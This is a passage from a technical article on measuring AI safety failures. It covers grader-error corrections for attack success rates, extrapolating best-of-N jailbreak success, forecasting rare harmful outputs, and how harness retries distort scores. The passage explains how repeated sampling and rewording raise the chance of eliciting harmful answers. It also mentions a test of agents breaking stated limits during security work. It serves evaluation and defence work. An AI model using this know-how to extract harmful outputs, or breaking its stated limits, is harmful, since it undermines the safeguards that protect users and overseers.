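The study also used small models, two of them from 2023, so its percentages are weak evidence about current commercial systems. Nguyen and colleagues ran no significance tests and did not repeat the full experiment. With 50 requests, sampling error can be up to about 14 points either way. That is too small to explain a difference between 96.0% and 2.7%, but it could easily reorder methods with similar scores. They also had no independent check of the model grader's accuracy, and two of the attack methods used the same Qwen3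 30B model to build their prompts or guide their search.

The records of which replies each grader received are also incomplete. In the repeated-request experiment, a scoring model appears to have selected the best of the 100 replies before the final grading. If the model grader received only that reply, its 50% is not a true any-attempt rate, because harmful replies among the other 99 could have gone uncounted.

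### Correcting a rate with hand labels

A tester can estimate the grader's errors by checking some of its decisions by hand. The sample must include both flagged and unflagged replies, because checking flagged replies finds only false positives. *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies the recorded success rate by the share of flagged replies that people judged harmful, which doesn't correct for false negatives. This method can also reduce the rate too much when a request has several flagged replies, since only one of them needs to be harmful for the request to count as a success.

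The check should also use the same number of attempts per request as the actual test. Suppose testers send 500 requests 20 times each, and the grader flags at least one reply for 150 of them, so the recorded any-attempt rate is 30%. The testers choose 60 flagged and 60 unflagged requests at random and read all 20 replies to each.

| Group | Requests in test | Requests checked | Checked requests with a harmful reply | Estimated total |
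|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one reply flagged | 150 | 60 | 24 (40%) | 60 |
| No reply flagged | 350 | 60 | 3 (5%) | 17.5 |

The corrected any-attempt rate is 77.5 out of 500, or 15.5%, about half the recorded rate. The same estimates give the grader's two error rates for whole requests. It caught 60 of an estimated 77.5 requests with a harmful reply, so t is 77.4%. It wrongly flagged 90 of the other 422.5, so f is 21.3%. These rates fit into a standard correction, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend for model graders:

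corrected rate = (recorded rate − f)/(t − f) = (0.300 − 0.213)/(0.774 − 0.213) = 0.155

If the grader's mistakes were independent, a false-positive rate of 21.3% over 20 attempts would correspond to about 1.2% per reply. A tester who checked only single replies might have thought the grader was excellent. At 100 attempts, the same grader would wrongly flag about 70% of safe requests, leaving little difference between t and f. The correction divides by that difference, so small errors in the estimates would then cause large errors in the result.

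Testers must also allow for how they chose the sample. Here they checked equal numbers of flagged and unflagged requests, although only 30% of the requests in the test were flagged. Calculating the error rates directly from the 120 checked requests would give a t of 89% and an f of 39%, and the formula would then produce an impossible rate of −17%.

The correction adds uncertainty. In this example the 95% interval runs from about 10% to 21%, mostly because the testers checked only 120 requests. Hand-grading 120 randomly chosen requests without an automatic grader would give a margin of about 6.5 points instead of 5.5, so the grader adds only a little precision here. Lee and colleagues tested seven model graders on a set of human preferences, and none was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat direct human grading with the same number of labels. Correcting the score is still better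 than leaving it uncorrected. In their simulations, intervals based on uncorrected scores almost never contained the true rate except at a few values, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

Low rates usually need the most correction. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the formula to a grader that recognised 87.1% of matching pairs of review comments and 96.8% of non-matching pairs. For that grader, the formula lowers a recorded rate of 5% to 2.1% but hardly changes a recorded rate of 20%.

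A developer who has set a maximum acceptable failure rate can adjust that limit instead of the recorded rate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) replaces a limit of a with f + (t − f)a. In the example, a 10% limit on the true rate becomes a 26.9% limit on the recorded rate. The grader recorded 30%, so the system fails.

All of this depends on the hand labels and the grader using the same criterion. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), reviewers checked 25 apparent false positives from graders that looked for factual errors. None was actually a false positive. In 22 cases the grader had found a real error, but the reference label covered only one error that the researchers had planted.

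Some tests can rely less on the grader. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents obey stated limits during security work. Agents could complete each task only by breaking a rule, so a simple program could prove some violations. A model grader examined only the remaining runs and found 331 more. In a blinded audit, the grader missed none of 36 violations and its only observed error was over-flagging, but with so few cases its true miss rate could still be as high as about 8%.

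Reusing error rates from an earlier test saves labelling, but it assumes that the grader's error rates are the same in both tests. Lee and colleagues show that their correction still works if the new test contains more or fewer failures than the earlier one, provided that t and f stay the same, but these can change when testers switch to another model. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which graders often mistook a safe style of reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely did so with other models. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, the HarmBench classifier recorded a higher attack success rate for Llama 2 than for Llama 3 (4.4% against 1.9%), while OpenAI Moderation recorded a lower one (3.5% against 7.7%). Human labels gave similar rates, 4.2% and 5.0%. A tester who compares two systems therefore needs a hand-labelled sample from each.

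## Estimating failure rates beyond the number of queries tested

A test that finds no failures limits how common failures can be, but the limit is often looser than it sounds. Suppose a tester makes n independent attempts and none of them fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

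n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

Here ln is the natural logarithm. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 attempts without a failure, the bound is 0.1%. A system with that failure rate would fail about 1,000 times in a million attempts but would still pass this test one time in 20. To lower the bound to one in a million, the tester would need three million attempts without a failure. The true rate may be far lower than the bound, or even zero, so the bound is not an estimate of it. The bound rises to about 4.7/n if the tester sees one failure and about 6.3/n if the tester sees two.

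This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble those the system will receive in use. If the attempts were 300 requests sent ten times each, and each request always gave the same outcome, the bound would be 1%. The calculation also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If the grader misses one failure in five, the bound becomes 3/(0.8n), or 1,250 failures per million attempts.

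### More attempts at the same requests

To extrapolate an any-attempt rate from 100 attempts to 1,000, the tester has to make an assumption about how elicitation probabilities vary between requests. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution. Its method, SABER, has three steps.

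1. Make n attempts at each harmful request and count the harmful answers.
2. Find the two parameters of the Beta distribution, α and β, that make those counts most likely. This fit uses the counts themselves, so it doesn't treat a count of zero as proof that p is zero.
3. Average the chance of no harmful answer in N attempts, (1 − p)^N, over the fitted distribution, and subtract the result from 1.

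The average in the last step has an exact formula, which for large N simplifies to a scaling law:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

The gamma function, Γ, extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. According to this law, each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the share of requests that have never produced a harmful answer by 10^(−α). A small α means that many requests have an elicitation probability close to zero, so the rate climbs slowly. (Feng and colleagues write at one point that risk grows quickly when α is small, but their formulas imply the opposite.)

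The tester has already measured ASR@n, so the extrapolation can start from there. This gives the anchored estimator, which doesn't use β and was the most accurate version in most of the tests:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

The Beta(0.4, 4) distribution from the earlier example, which Feng and colleagues use in simulations, shows how much variation between requests matters.

| Attempts per request | ASR@N with Beta(0.4, 4) | ASR@N if every request has p = 9.1% |
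|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 89% | over 99.9% |

A tester who measured 73.6% at 100 attempts and estimated α as 0.4 would predict 1 − 0.264 × 0.1^0.4, or 89.5%, at 1,000 attempts.

Because α controls the growth, an attack method with a lower success rate on one attempt can have a higher rate after many. Against GPT-4.1 mini, the fitted distributions imply that one method succeeds on about 27% of single attempts and another on about 15%. The second method overtook the first by the 15th attempt, and after 1,000 attempts it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the first.

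Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests, using all 12 combinations of three attack methods, two models and two graders. They made 10,000 attempts at each request to establish the true rates, then predicted ASR@1,000 from 100 of those attempts drawn at random. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, which is the figure in the abstract and matches the mean of the 12 errors in the results table. The introduction gives 1.25, but no table supports that figure.

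The baseline method was off by 12.04 points. It puts each request's observed success rate, p, into 1 − (1 − p)^N. A request with no harmful answer in 100 attempts gets a p of zero, so the method predicts that it will never produce one, however large N is.

SABER's errors were mostly underestimates, which are usually more dangerous than overestimates in a safety test. Its prediction was too low in nine of the 12 combinations, by as much as 6 points, and too high in only two.

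The test was also fairly easy, because the extrapolation covered only a tenfold increase and the same 159 requests supplied both the data and the true rates. When Feng and colleagues fitted the distribution to just 40 of the requests, the average error rose from 1.7 to 2.9 points. Their confidence interval for the anchored estimator allows for error in α but treats the measured ASR@n as exact, so it is too narrow for claims about a wider population of requests.

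Testers can also use the formula in reverse to estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a target rate. For a target of 95%, predictions based on 200 attempts per request were 466, 382 and 197, while the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These results are encouraging but provide little evidence about long extrapolations, because all three true numbers were less than two and a half times the 200 attempts used to make the predictions.

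The biggest weakness is the assumed shape of the distribution near zero. The Beta distribution passed a goodness-of-fit check in nine of the 12 combinations, and Feng and colleagues suggest that the other three failed because they had too many requests with success rates close to 0% or 100%. A Beta distribution also implies that every request will eventually produce a harmful answer, but a hard filter might always block some requests. If a share z of requests can never succeed, ASR@N levels off at 1 − z.

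A hundred attempts per request can't show how the failure rate will grow with more attempts. Suppose 26% of requests have produced no harmful answer after 100 attempts each. If none of them ever can, the share of requests that produce at least one harmful answer stays at 74%. If each has a 1-in-1,000 chance per attempt, that share reaches about 89% at 1,000 attempts and almost 100% at 10,000. A Beta(0.4, 4) distribution also predicts about 89% at 1,000 attempts, but 96% at 10,000.

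### The worst of many new requests

SABER predicts what happens when people repeat requests in the test set. A deployed model also receives requests that nobody tested, and one of them may be much more dangerous than anything in the test set. Erik Jones and colleagues studied this problem in the 2025 paper behind Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*.

Their method uses only the highest elicitation probabilities among the requests in the test set. Let Q(M) be the elicitation probability that one request in M exceeds. In a test of 1,000 requests, the tenth-highest value is roughly Q(100) and the highest is roughly Q(1,000). The aim is to predict Q(M) for a much larger M.

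Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores lie close to a straight line:

ln(1/M) = a × score + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores by ordinary least squares, extend the line to a larger M, and convert the score back into a probability. (The rearranged equation in the paper has the wrong sign on b.)

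For a simplified example with two points instead of ten, suppose the tenth-highest of 1,000 requests has an elicitation probability of 10^(−4) and the highest has 10^(−3). A tenfold increase in M has then reduced the exponent from 4 to 3, which multiplies it by 0.75. On a straight line, the same factor applies to every further tenfold increase, so the exponent falls to 2.25 for 10,000 requests and about 1.69 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 requests should therefore produce the behaviour in about 2% of attempts, compared with 0.1% for the worst request in the test.

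Three measures of risk follow from these forecasts.

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among M requests. The forecast is Q(M), or about 2% in the example with 100,000 requests.
- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of requests whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 2%, it is about one in 100,000 in the example.
- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one failure when users send each of M requests once. It equals 1 minus the product of all the (1 − p) values. If 100,000 requests each have a 1-in-100,000 chance of failure, the aggregate risk is 63%, even though no single request looks dangerous.

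In the main experiment, another model wrote 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. Jones and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model of each. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 requests.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The paper gives no such percentage for its baseline, which fits a log-normal curve to all the requests instead of only the highest. The average error on a logarithmic scale was 1.7 powers of ten for the tail method and 2.4 for the baseline. If the 72% and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Many of the probabilities were so small that such misses had little practical effect, and the average absolute error was below 0.02.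 Anthropic's summary gives a success rate of 86%, but only for forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000.

The tail method also did better on the other two measures. For behaviour frequency, its average error was about 0.8 powers of ten, compared with about 3.7 for the baseline. For aggregate risk, it was 1.3, compared with 2.5. The tail method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of forecasts, and the baseline did so in 72%. Average error doesn't show how often a method underestimates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a score that lets evaluators choose how much more to penalise underestimates than overestimates.

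To save computing time, most of these experiments measured the probability that the model would write one particular sentence. Testers can calculate this probability from the model's token probabilities without sampling any replies. But a model can give the same harmful information in many other wordings, so the true probability of eliciting it was probably higher.

A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku came closer to an ordinary safety test. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 replies to each request and checked them for a relevant keyword. Forecasts for up to 10,000 requests had an average error of 0.17 powers of ten, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the worst request in the test would remain the worst. This result suggests that the method can also work with probabilities measured by sampling, although a keyword doesn't prove that a reply is harmful.

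The fit has only ten points, so one unusual request can tilt the line, and the test set may be too small to show what the extreme tail looks like. None of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues covered more than three powers of ten, and going from 1,000 requests to a billion covers six, although they argue that forecasting for billions of requests requires only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. The models date from 2024, so the accuracy figures may not apply to current systems.

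### Drawing from a model that fails more often

Both forecasting methods start from measured outcomes, and ordinary sampling is a slow way to measure small probabilities. If a request fails once in 100,000 attempts, a tester needs about ten million attempts to see 100 failures. Importance sampling is a way to do it with fewer. The tester draws replies from an altered model that fails more often, then gives each reply a weight to correct for the change:

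estimate = (1/k) × Σ [P(x)/Q(x)] × h(x)

The sum runs over k sampled replies. P(x) is the probability of reply x under the original model, and Q(x) is its probability under the altered one. The value of h(x) is 1 if the grader marks the reply as a failure and 0 if not.

Imagine a model that can give only three replies to a request.

| Reply | Original model | Altered model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
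| Refusal | 99.90% | 50% | not needed, because h is 0 |
| Harmful reply A | 0.02% | 10% | 0.002 |
| Harmful reply B | 0.08% | 40% | 0.002 |

In 100 draws from the altered model, the tester should see about ten copies of A and 40 of B. The estimate is 50 × 0.002/100, or 0.1%, which is the original model's correct rate. Its standard error is about 0.01 percentage points. Ordinary sampling would need about 100,000 attempts to be that precise, and 100 ordinary attempts would produce no failures 90% of the time.

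The saving is so large here because the altered model makes both harmful replies more common by the same factor. Suppose instead that it refuses 50% of the time, gives reply A 49.9% of the time and gives reply B 0.1% of the time. If each run has 100 draws, about nine runs in ten will contain no copy of B, and their estimate will be about 0.02%, five times too low. A run with one copy of B will give an estimate of about 0.82%, eight times too high, because that copy has a weight of 0.8. The method is still correct on average, but almost every run is badly wrong, and a run without B gives no sign of the error.

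Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They also note that a reply's weight is the product of one ratio per token, so small differences accumulate. If the two models differ by 1% per token, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about 145 over 500 tokens.

### Checking the claimed savings

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to 313 harmful requests and five open models. With ordinary sampling, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when sampled once at temperature 0, but to 74.0% at least once when sampled 10,000 times at temperature 1. With so many attempts, false positives could account for some of the increase.

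Angell and colleagues created the altered model by changing the original model's internal activity to make refusals less likely. They then adjusted the change to keep the two models reasonably similar, which prevents a few replies from getting very large weights.

Angell and colleagues base their claim of 10 to 20 times fewer samples on a comparison of 500 to 1,000 draws from the altered model with 10,000 ordinary attempts. The estimates generally agreed, so the claim is fair for failures that 10,000 attempts can measure well, but it is weaker for the rarest failures. They write in the abstract that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 10,000 ordinary attempts produce one failure on average and none at all 37% of the time. They excluded requests where the ordinary estimate was zero, so near that rate they were checking their method against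 counts of one or two failures.

In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri later claimed that they could estimate rare failure rates by sampling 30 times fewer responses. They blend a model with a less safe version of itself in several proportions, measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request, and extrapolate to the original model. They found that the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line as the original's share of the blend increases. For example, if blends containing 70%, 80% and 90% of the original complied in 10%, 1% and 0.1% of attempts, they would predict that the original complies in about 0.01%.

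The thirtyfold figure measures how well the method ranks requests, not how accurately it estimates such rates. Pernice and Aranguri took requests that Qwen 3 4B had refused 100 times out of 100 and divided them into those it answered at least once in 100,000 attempts and those it never answered. They scored how well each method told the two groups apart using the AUROC, which is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen request from the first group above one from the second. Their method matched the AUROC of ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer attempts. It could rank requests well even if every rate it estimated were off by a factor of ten.

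They also report that their method beat importance sampling, but they drew their samples directly from the less safe version, without the adjustments Angell and colleagues made to keep the weights stable. The comparison therefore doesn't show that extrapolation beats well-tuned importance sampling. Extrapolation can also be biased if the line bends before it reaches the original model, whereas importance sampling is correct on average.

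Yang and colleagues claim the largest gain in efficiency, for much rarer events. They train the altered model to produce the event more often while limiting how far it moves from the original. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on GPT-2 Small and a Gemma 2 model with 2.6 billion parameters. For events rarer than one in ten million, in the experiments where they could best verify the answer, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the computation used for training.

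In those experiments, the researchers tested whether particular tokens appeared in the output, because they could calculate reliable reference probabilities for such events. They didn't measure harmful advice or destructive actions. The estimates were also rough. After training, estimates using 128 samples each had an average 95th-percentile error of 1.2 powers of ten, a factor of about 16. That may be accurate enough to tell a risk of one in a million from one in a billion, but not to show whether a small change had made the model safer.

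Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, generate many replies in parallel from the original model rather than the altered one. They pause at intervals to group the unfinished replies by how likely they seem to end in a failure. They then copy replies that seem likely to fail and drop some of the others, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

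Suppose eight unfinished replies each have a weight of 1/8, and all but the eighth look like refusals. The tester could continue with four copies of the eighth reply, each with a weight of 1/32, and four of the refusals, each with a weight of 7/32. If one of the four copies ends in a harmful answer, the estimated rate is 1/32, whereas eight ordinary samples cannot give an estimate between zero and 1/8. Liu and colleagues prove that the method is correct on average however the tester sorts the replies, although poor sorting makes it less precise. Testers can also reuse the same replies if they later change the definition of failure.

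Most outside testers of commercial systems can't use methods that adjust a model or read its internal activity. When applied to the model alone, these methods also leave out the provider's filters, so they may overestimate how often a customer would receive a harmful answer. Developers can use them more easily, and get both an estimated failure rate and examples of failures, which they need to fix a failure. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) treats estimating how often rare events occur and exploring what they look like as separate tasks.

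### Sampling deployed traffic

Once a system is in use, its operator can measure failures in real traffic instead of predicting them from a test. The result depends on how the operator chooses which replies to check.

If every reply has the same chance of being sampled, the share of failures in the sample estimates the rate in all traffic. If reviewers find no failures in a sample of n replies, the 3/n bound applies. Random sampling is inefficient when failures are rare, and the sample may include many nearly identical requests from one heavy user. To limit that repetition, the operator can sample users first, then a few replies from each, and weight the results by each user's traffic.

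A stratified sample divides traffic into groups and takes a separate random sample from each. Suppose 2% of a million replies concern computer security, and reviewers check 1,000 replies from that group and 1,000 from the rest. They find 20 failures in the security group (2%) and one in the rest (0.1%). The overall rate is

0.02 × 2% + 0.98 × 0.1% = 0.138%

Dividing all 21 failures by all 2,000 replies would give 1.05%, more than seven times too high, because the reviewers deliberately made security replies a far larger share of the sample than they are of traffic.

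A flag-triggered sample contains only replies that a classifier, a user complaint or some other alarm has picked out. If a classifier flags 1,000 of the million replies and reviewers confirm 400 failures, 40% of the flags were correct. The overall failure rate is still unknown because nobody has reviewed the other 999,000 replies, and the 400 confirmed failures show only that at least 0.04% of all replies failed. A more sensitive classifier would also find more failures next month even if the system had not changed.

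The operator can use the flags in a valid estimate by also checking a random sample of unflagged replies. Suppose reviewers check 3,000 of them and find one failure. Each unflagged reply had a 1-in-333 chance of selection, so that failure represents about 333 failures, which brings the estimated total to 733, or 0.073%. Weighting each failure by 1 divided by its chance of selection works for the same reason as the weights in importance sampling.

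If the reviewers had found no failures in the 3,000 unflagged replies, the 0.1% upper bound on the failure rate would still allow about 1,000 failures beyond the 400 already confirmed. The flagged replies provide useful examples, but most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged ones.

An operator can't predict how failures will accumulate from the overall failure rate alone, even if that rate is correct. Feng and colleagues consider a stream in which only some prompts are harmful. Suppose 10 of 1,000 prompts are harmful, and their probabilities of eliciting a harmful answer follow a Beta(0.4, 4) distribution. The chance of at least one harmful answer is about 60% if the 10 prompts all make different requests, but about 40% if they all make the same request, because the model may almost never answer that request.

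### Changed requests and adaptive users

A failure rate depends on the mix of requests, so it can rise even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model fails on 1% of coding requests and 0.01% of others. If 1% of requests involve coding, the overall failure rate is about 0.02%. If a new product raises that share to 50%, the overall rate rises to about 0.5%, about 25 times the old rate. The 3/n bound calculated from the old traffic therefore does not apply to the new traffic.

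If the mix of requests changes, an operator who has stratified the sample can recalculate the overall rate using each group's new share, as long as the failure rate within each group hasn't changed. This doesn't work for a completely new kind of request, because the sample has no failure rate for it. SABER has the same limitation, because α and β describe one set of requests with one attack method, model and grader. Importance sampling can accurately measure the risk of a given request, but the result doesn't carry over to untested requests.

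An estimated failure rate for one request may not hold when the request is reworded. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to get around the safeguards. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the rewording with the highest estimate. Choosing the highest of 25 estimates tends to exaggerate the difference, but ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers in fewer attempts.

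At those rates, someone who repeated the original wording would need about a million attempts on average to get a harmful answer, while someone who found the best rewording would need about five. Adaptive users are a problem for every forecast based on a fixed set of requests, because they learn from refusals and move towards requests that are more likely to elicit harmful answers. Past traffic therefore underestimates their chance of success.

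Angell and colleagues also accurately predicted the worst-case risk on "unseen" requests. But they randomly assigned 30% of the rewordings of the same 309 requests to fitting and 70% to checking, so the fitting data included a close variant of nearly every unseen wording. Jones and colleagues likewise drew the requests for the test and the simulated deployment from a single source, and included no adaptive users.

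Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past usage or small beta tests, then monitoring the highest elicitation probability during deployment and updating the forecast. This would help with gradual changes in traffic, but it would be less useful against a new attack that spreads quickly, because the operator can't include the new requests in the forecast until people start sending them.

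## Retries and stopping rules

A harness may try again because a reply got lost, a task crashed, the model refused or the answer was wrong. Test reports often call all of these "retries", but they affect the measured rate differently.

| What the harness does | Effect on the measured rate |
|---|---|
| Resends a lost call | Usually none |
| Reruns a crashed task | Removes the effect of crashes, which is right only if the agent didn't cause them |
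| Resamples a refusal | Turns the refusal rate into the share of tasks refused every time |
| Tries again after a wrong answer | Turns the success rate into an any-attempt rate |

Resending lost model calls can bias a test unless the calls are lost at random. *ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) resends any call that takes longer than two minutes, up to five times. If a model sometimes writes very long replies, this rule discards them and keeps the shorter ones, so the test no longer measures the model's usual behaviour.

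Resending a call to a tool is riskier, because the tool may already have acted. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) describes an agent that asks a service to create something, such as a software release, and gets no answer. The request may have failed, still be running, or have succeeded without showing up yet. A plain retry creates a duplicate in the last two cases. Liu and colleagues consider a retry justified only if the agent has proof that the original request ended without effect, or if the service recognises repeated requests by an identifying key. The same applies to a harness that resends tool calls automatically, since the grader may find two releases and blame the agent.

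*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) points out that retries at different layers of the software multiply. If three layers each allow three tries, one call can go out 27 times.

Retrying refused tasks can make refusals almost disappear from the results. If a model refuses a task 20% of the time and the harness allows three retries, the recorded refusal rate falls to 0.2^4, or 0.16%, assuming independent attempts. *EffGen* (2026) describes software for building agents on small models. The software avoids this problem by never automatically retrying refusals.

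Retrying after a badly formatted answer is a milder version of retrying after a wrong one. *MathlibPR* (2026), a test on proposed changes to a library of formal mathematics, resends failed requests up to three times. Separately, if a model's reply has the wrong format, the harness shows the model that reply and the error message, and allows up to two repairs. Agents get no such repairs, so a formatting mistake that makes an agent fail a question may not affect a plain model's result.

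### What rerunning crashes does to a score

Suppose each run of a task succeeds with probability s, crashes with probability c and otherwise ends in a wrong answer. The harness reruns the task only after a crash, up to r times. The task succeeds on the first run with probability s, on the second with probability cs (a crash, then a success), on the third with probability c²s, and so on. Adding these up gives

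score = s(1 + c + c² + … + c^r) = s(1 − c^(r+1))/(1 − c)

If each run succeeds with probability s = 0.3 and crashes with probability c = 0.4, the score is 30% without reruns, 42% when a crashed run can be rerun once, 46.8% with two reruns and 48.7% with three. The score can't exceed s/(1 − c), or 50%, which is the success rate among runs that don't crash, however many reruns the tester allows. The share of wrong answers also rises from 30% to 48.7% with three reruns. In a safety test, rerunning crashes would raise the attack success rate in the same way.

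If a faulty server stops 40% of runs at random, the agent would have succeeded half the time on a working server. The 49% score with reruns is close to that rate, while the 30% score without them counts server faults as agent failures. But if the agent causes the crashes, perhaps by deleting a file it needs, a user who runs it once will succeed only 30% of the time. The 49% would be accurate for a user whose system reruns crashed tasks, although that user would pay for an average of 1.6 runs per task.

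Reruns can exaggerate an agent's ability even when the equipment caused the original failures. For example, suppose half of an agent's runs are short and succeed 50% of the time, while the other half are long and succeed 10% of the time. On working equipment, the agent would score 30%. If a server fault stops 80% of the long runs and none of the short ones, c is again 0.4, but unlimited reruns raise the score to 43%. This is because the harness replaces each stopped run until one finishes, and most runs that finish are short.

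The tester therefore needs to know what caused the crashes and whether the crashed runs would otherwise have gone as well as the others. Even without that information, the first runs limit the range of possible scores on working equipment, as they do for refused tasks. In the original example, the agent's score must lie between 30% and 70%.

### Error settings in Inspect

UK AISI's guide to errors describes Inspect's separate settings for these decisions. In the table, "refusal" means a block by the provider, not a refusal the model writes in ordinary prose.

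| Setting | Default | Effect when on |
|---|---|---|
| fail_on_error | On | The first task error stops the evaluation, or the tester can allow a share (such as 10%) or a number of errors |
| retry_on_error | Off | Inspect reruns a task that ends in an error, once or up to a chosen number of times |
| score_on_error | Off | The grader scores whatever the agent had done when the error occurred |
| retry_refusals | Off | Some agents try again after a refusal |
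| fail_on_refusal | Off | A refusal becomes an error |

Leaving errors unscored instead of grading them can change the score more than changing the number of retries. Suppose a tester tolerates errors, and every task has the same 30% chance of success and 40% chance of a crash. If the work left by a crashed run always fails the grader's check, the expected scores are as follows.

| Reruns allowed | Errors left unscored | Errors scored |
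|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 30% |
| Three | 50% | 48.7% |

When Inspect leaves errors unscored, it excludes them from the total, so the score is 50% with or without reruns. When it scores them, reruns raise the score from 30% to almost 49%. Inspect applies score_on_error only after the last permitted rerun, so earlier crashes don't lower the score. Whoever writes the grader can similarly have it return a score, raise an error or mark the task as unscored when something goes wrong.

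According to UK AISI, a refusal counts as a task error when fail_on_refusal is on, and retry_on_error reruns tasks that end in errors. A tester who uses both should check that the harness isn't resampling refusals unintentionally, since the combination may have this effect.

Suppose an agent normally solves 50% of tasks, but a bug like the one in UK AISI's warning about retries crashes half of its runs on 20 of 100 tasks, leaving a 25% chance of success on each. If crashes count as failures and are not rerun, the agent scores 45%. If each crashed run can be rerun up to three times, it scores 49.4%, so the bug has almost no effect on the score.

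Comparing retried tasks with the rest, as UK AISI recommends, would probably reveal nothing here, because only about ten tasks would need a rerun and their final success rate would be about 44%, compared with 50% for the others. Looking at which tasks crashed would be more informative. Inspect's error_retries field records the errors behind each rerun, and here they would all come from the same 20 tasks.

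Inspect can also manage a set of evaluations and repeat those that don't finish properly. When it repeats an evaluation, it reruns tasks that ended in an error, even if score_on_error has already scored them. A tester who had decided to count a crash as a result may therefore give the agent another attempt.

Tasks that hang are a particular problem for tests of agents. If the whole program dies, Inspect by default marks the unfinished tasks as cancelled and reruns them later. The same few tasks can then hang again, and this can repeat indefinitely. The tester can instead record them as final errors, and can set a limit so that a provider outage doesn't turn most of the test into errors. An evaluation that ends this way may have the status "success" despite containing errors, so the status doesn't show whether every task finished.

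A rerun may also start partway through a task. UK AISI lists a recent change to Inspect that makes reruns after errors resume from the latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the work so far. The rerun formula assumes that every rerun starts fresh with the same s and c, but an agent that resumes from a checkpoint keeps both its earlier progress and any earlier mistakes.

### How published tests treat timeouts and crashes

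*PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests whether personal agents learn from earlier sessions. It scores a timed-out or crashed session as zero and doesn't rerun it. This rule is simple and leaves no room for favourable judgements, but it counts equipment faults against the agent.

The agents in the study differ in how they handle lost model calls. Nanobot retries a failed call three times, while the test adds no retries for ZeroClaw. If the provider lost 5% of calls at random, an agent that needed 20 calls and never retried would finish a session only 36% of the time. With three retries per call, it would almost always finish. ZeroClaw's own software may retry some calls, so the real difference may be smaller. This difference affects comparisons between agents more than the study's main result, which compares each agent with and without access to its earlier work under the same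 retry settings.

Li and colleagues test agents on simulated office services and limit each task to five minutes. When an agent running in a container (an isolated software environment) exceeds the limit, the harness stops the container and records a zero. If the agent instead runs in a simpler loop without a full agent program, the grader scores the work done so far. This more lenient rule seems to apply to the study's baseline, so it can't explain why the best agent program scored 15.7 points higher than the baseline.

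Their rule for grader failures is more questionable. If the model that grades part of a task fails to respond, that part gets half marks. On most tasks, that part can make up as much as 55% of the completion score, which is 80% of the total. A failed call can therefore add as much as 22 points out of 100 to worthless work or take as much as 22 from perfect work.

Li and colleagues also measure retrying as a skill. Their simulated services deliberately disrupt a quarter of calls, and 20% of the score depends on whether the agent recovers. If the harness silently retried those calls, it would do part of the agent's task. Every model and agent program in the main results scored 100% on recovery, so this part of the test didn't distinguish between them.

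*HippoCamp* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents find information in a person's files. It sets a budget for each method in advance, based on how that method normally works, instead of giving them all the same limits. The test harness records the number of retries when the method makes it available. Separate budgets let each method run as its designers intended, but a higher score may partly reflect a larger budget.

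Other tests allow reruns only for certain faults. In *InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents on operating and repairing computer systems, the harness repeats a failed set-up without scoring it, but everything counts once the task begins. An agent that cuts off its own network connection fails the affected checks, so it can't get another attempt by breaking its environment. However, a real equipment fault after the start also counts against the agent.

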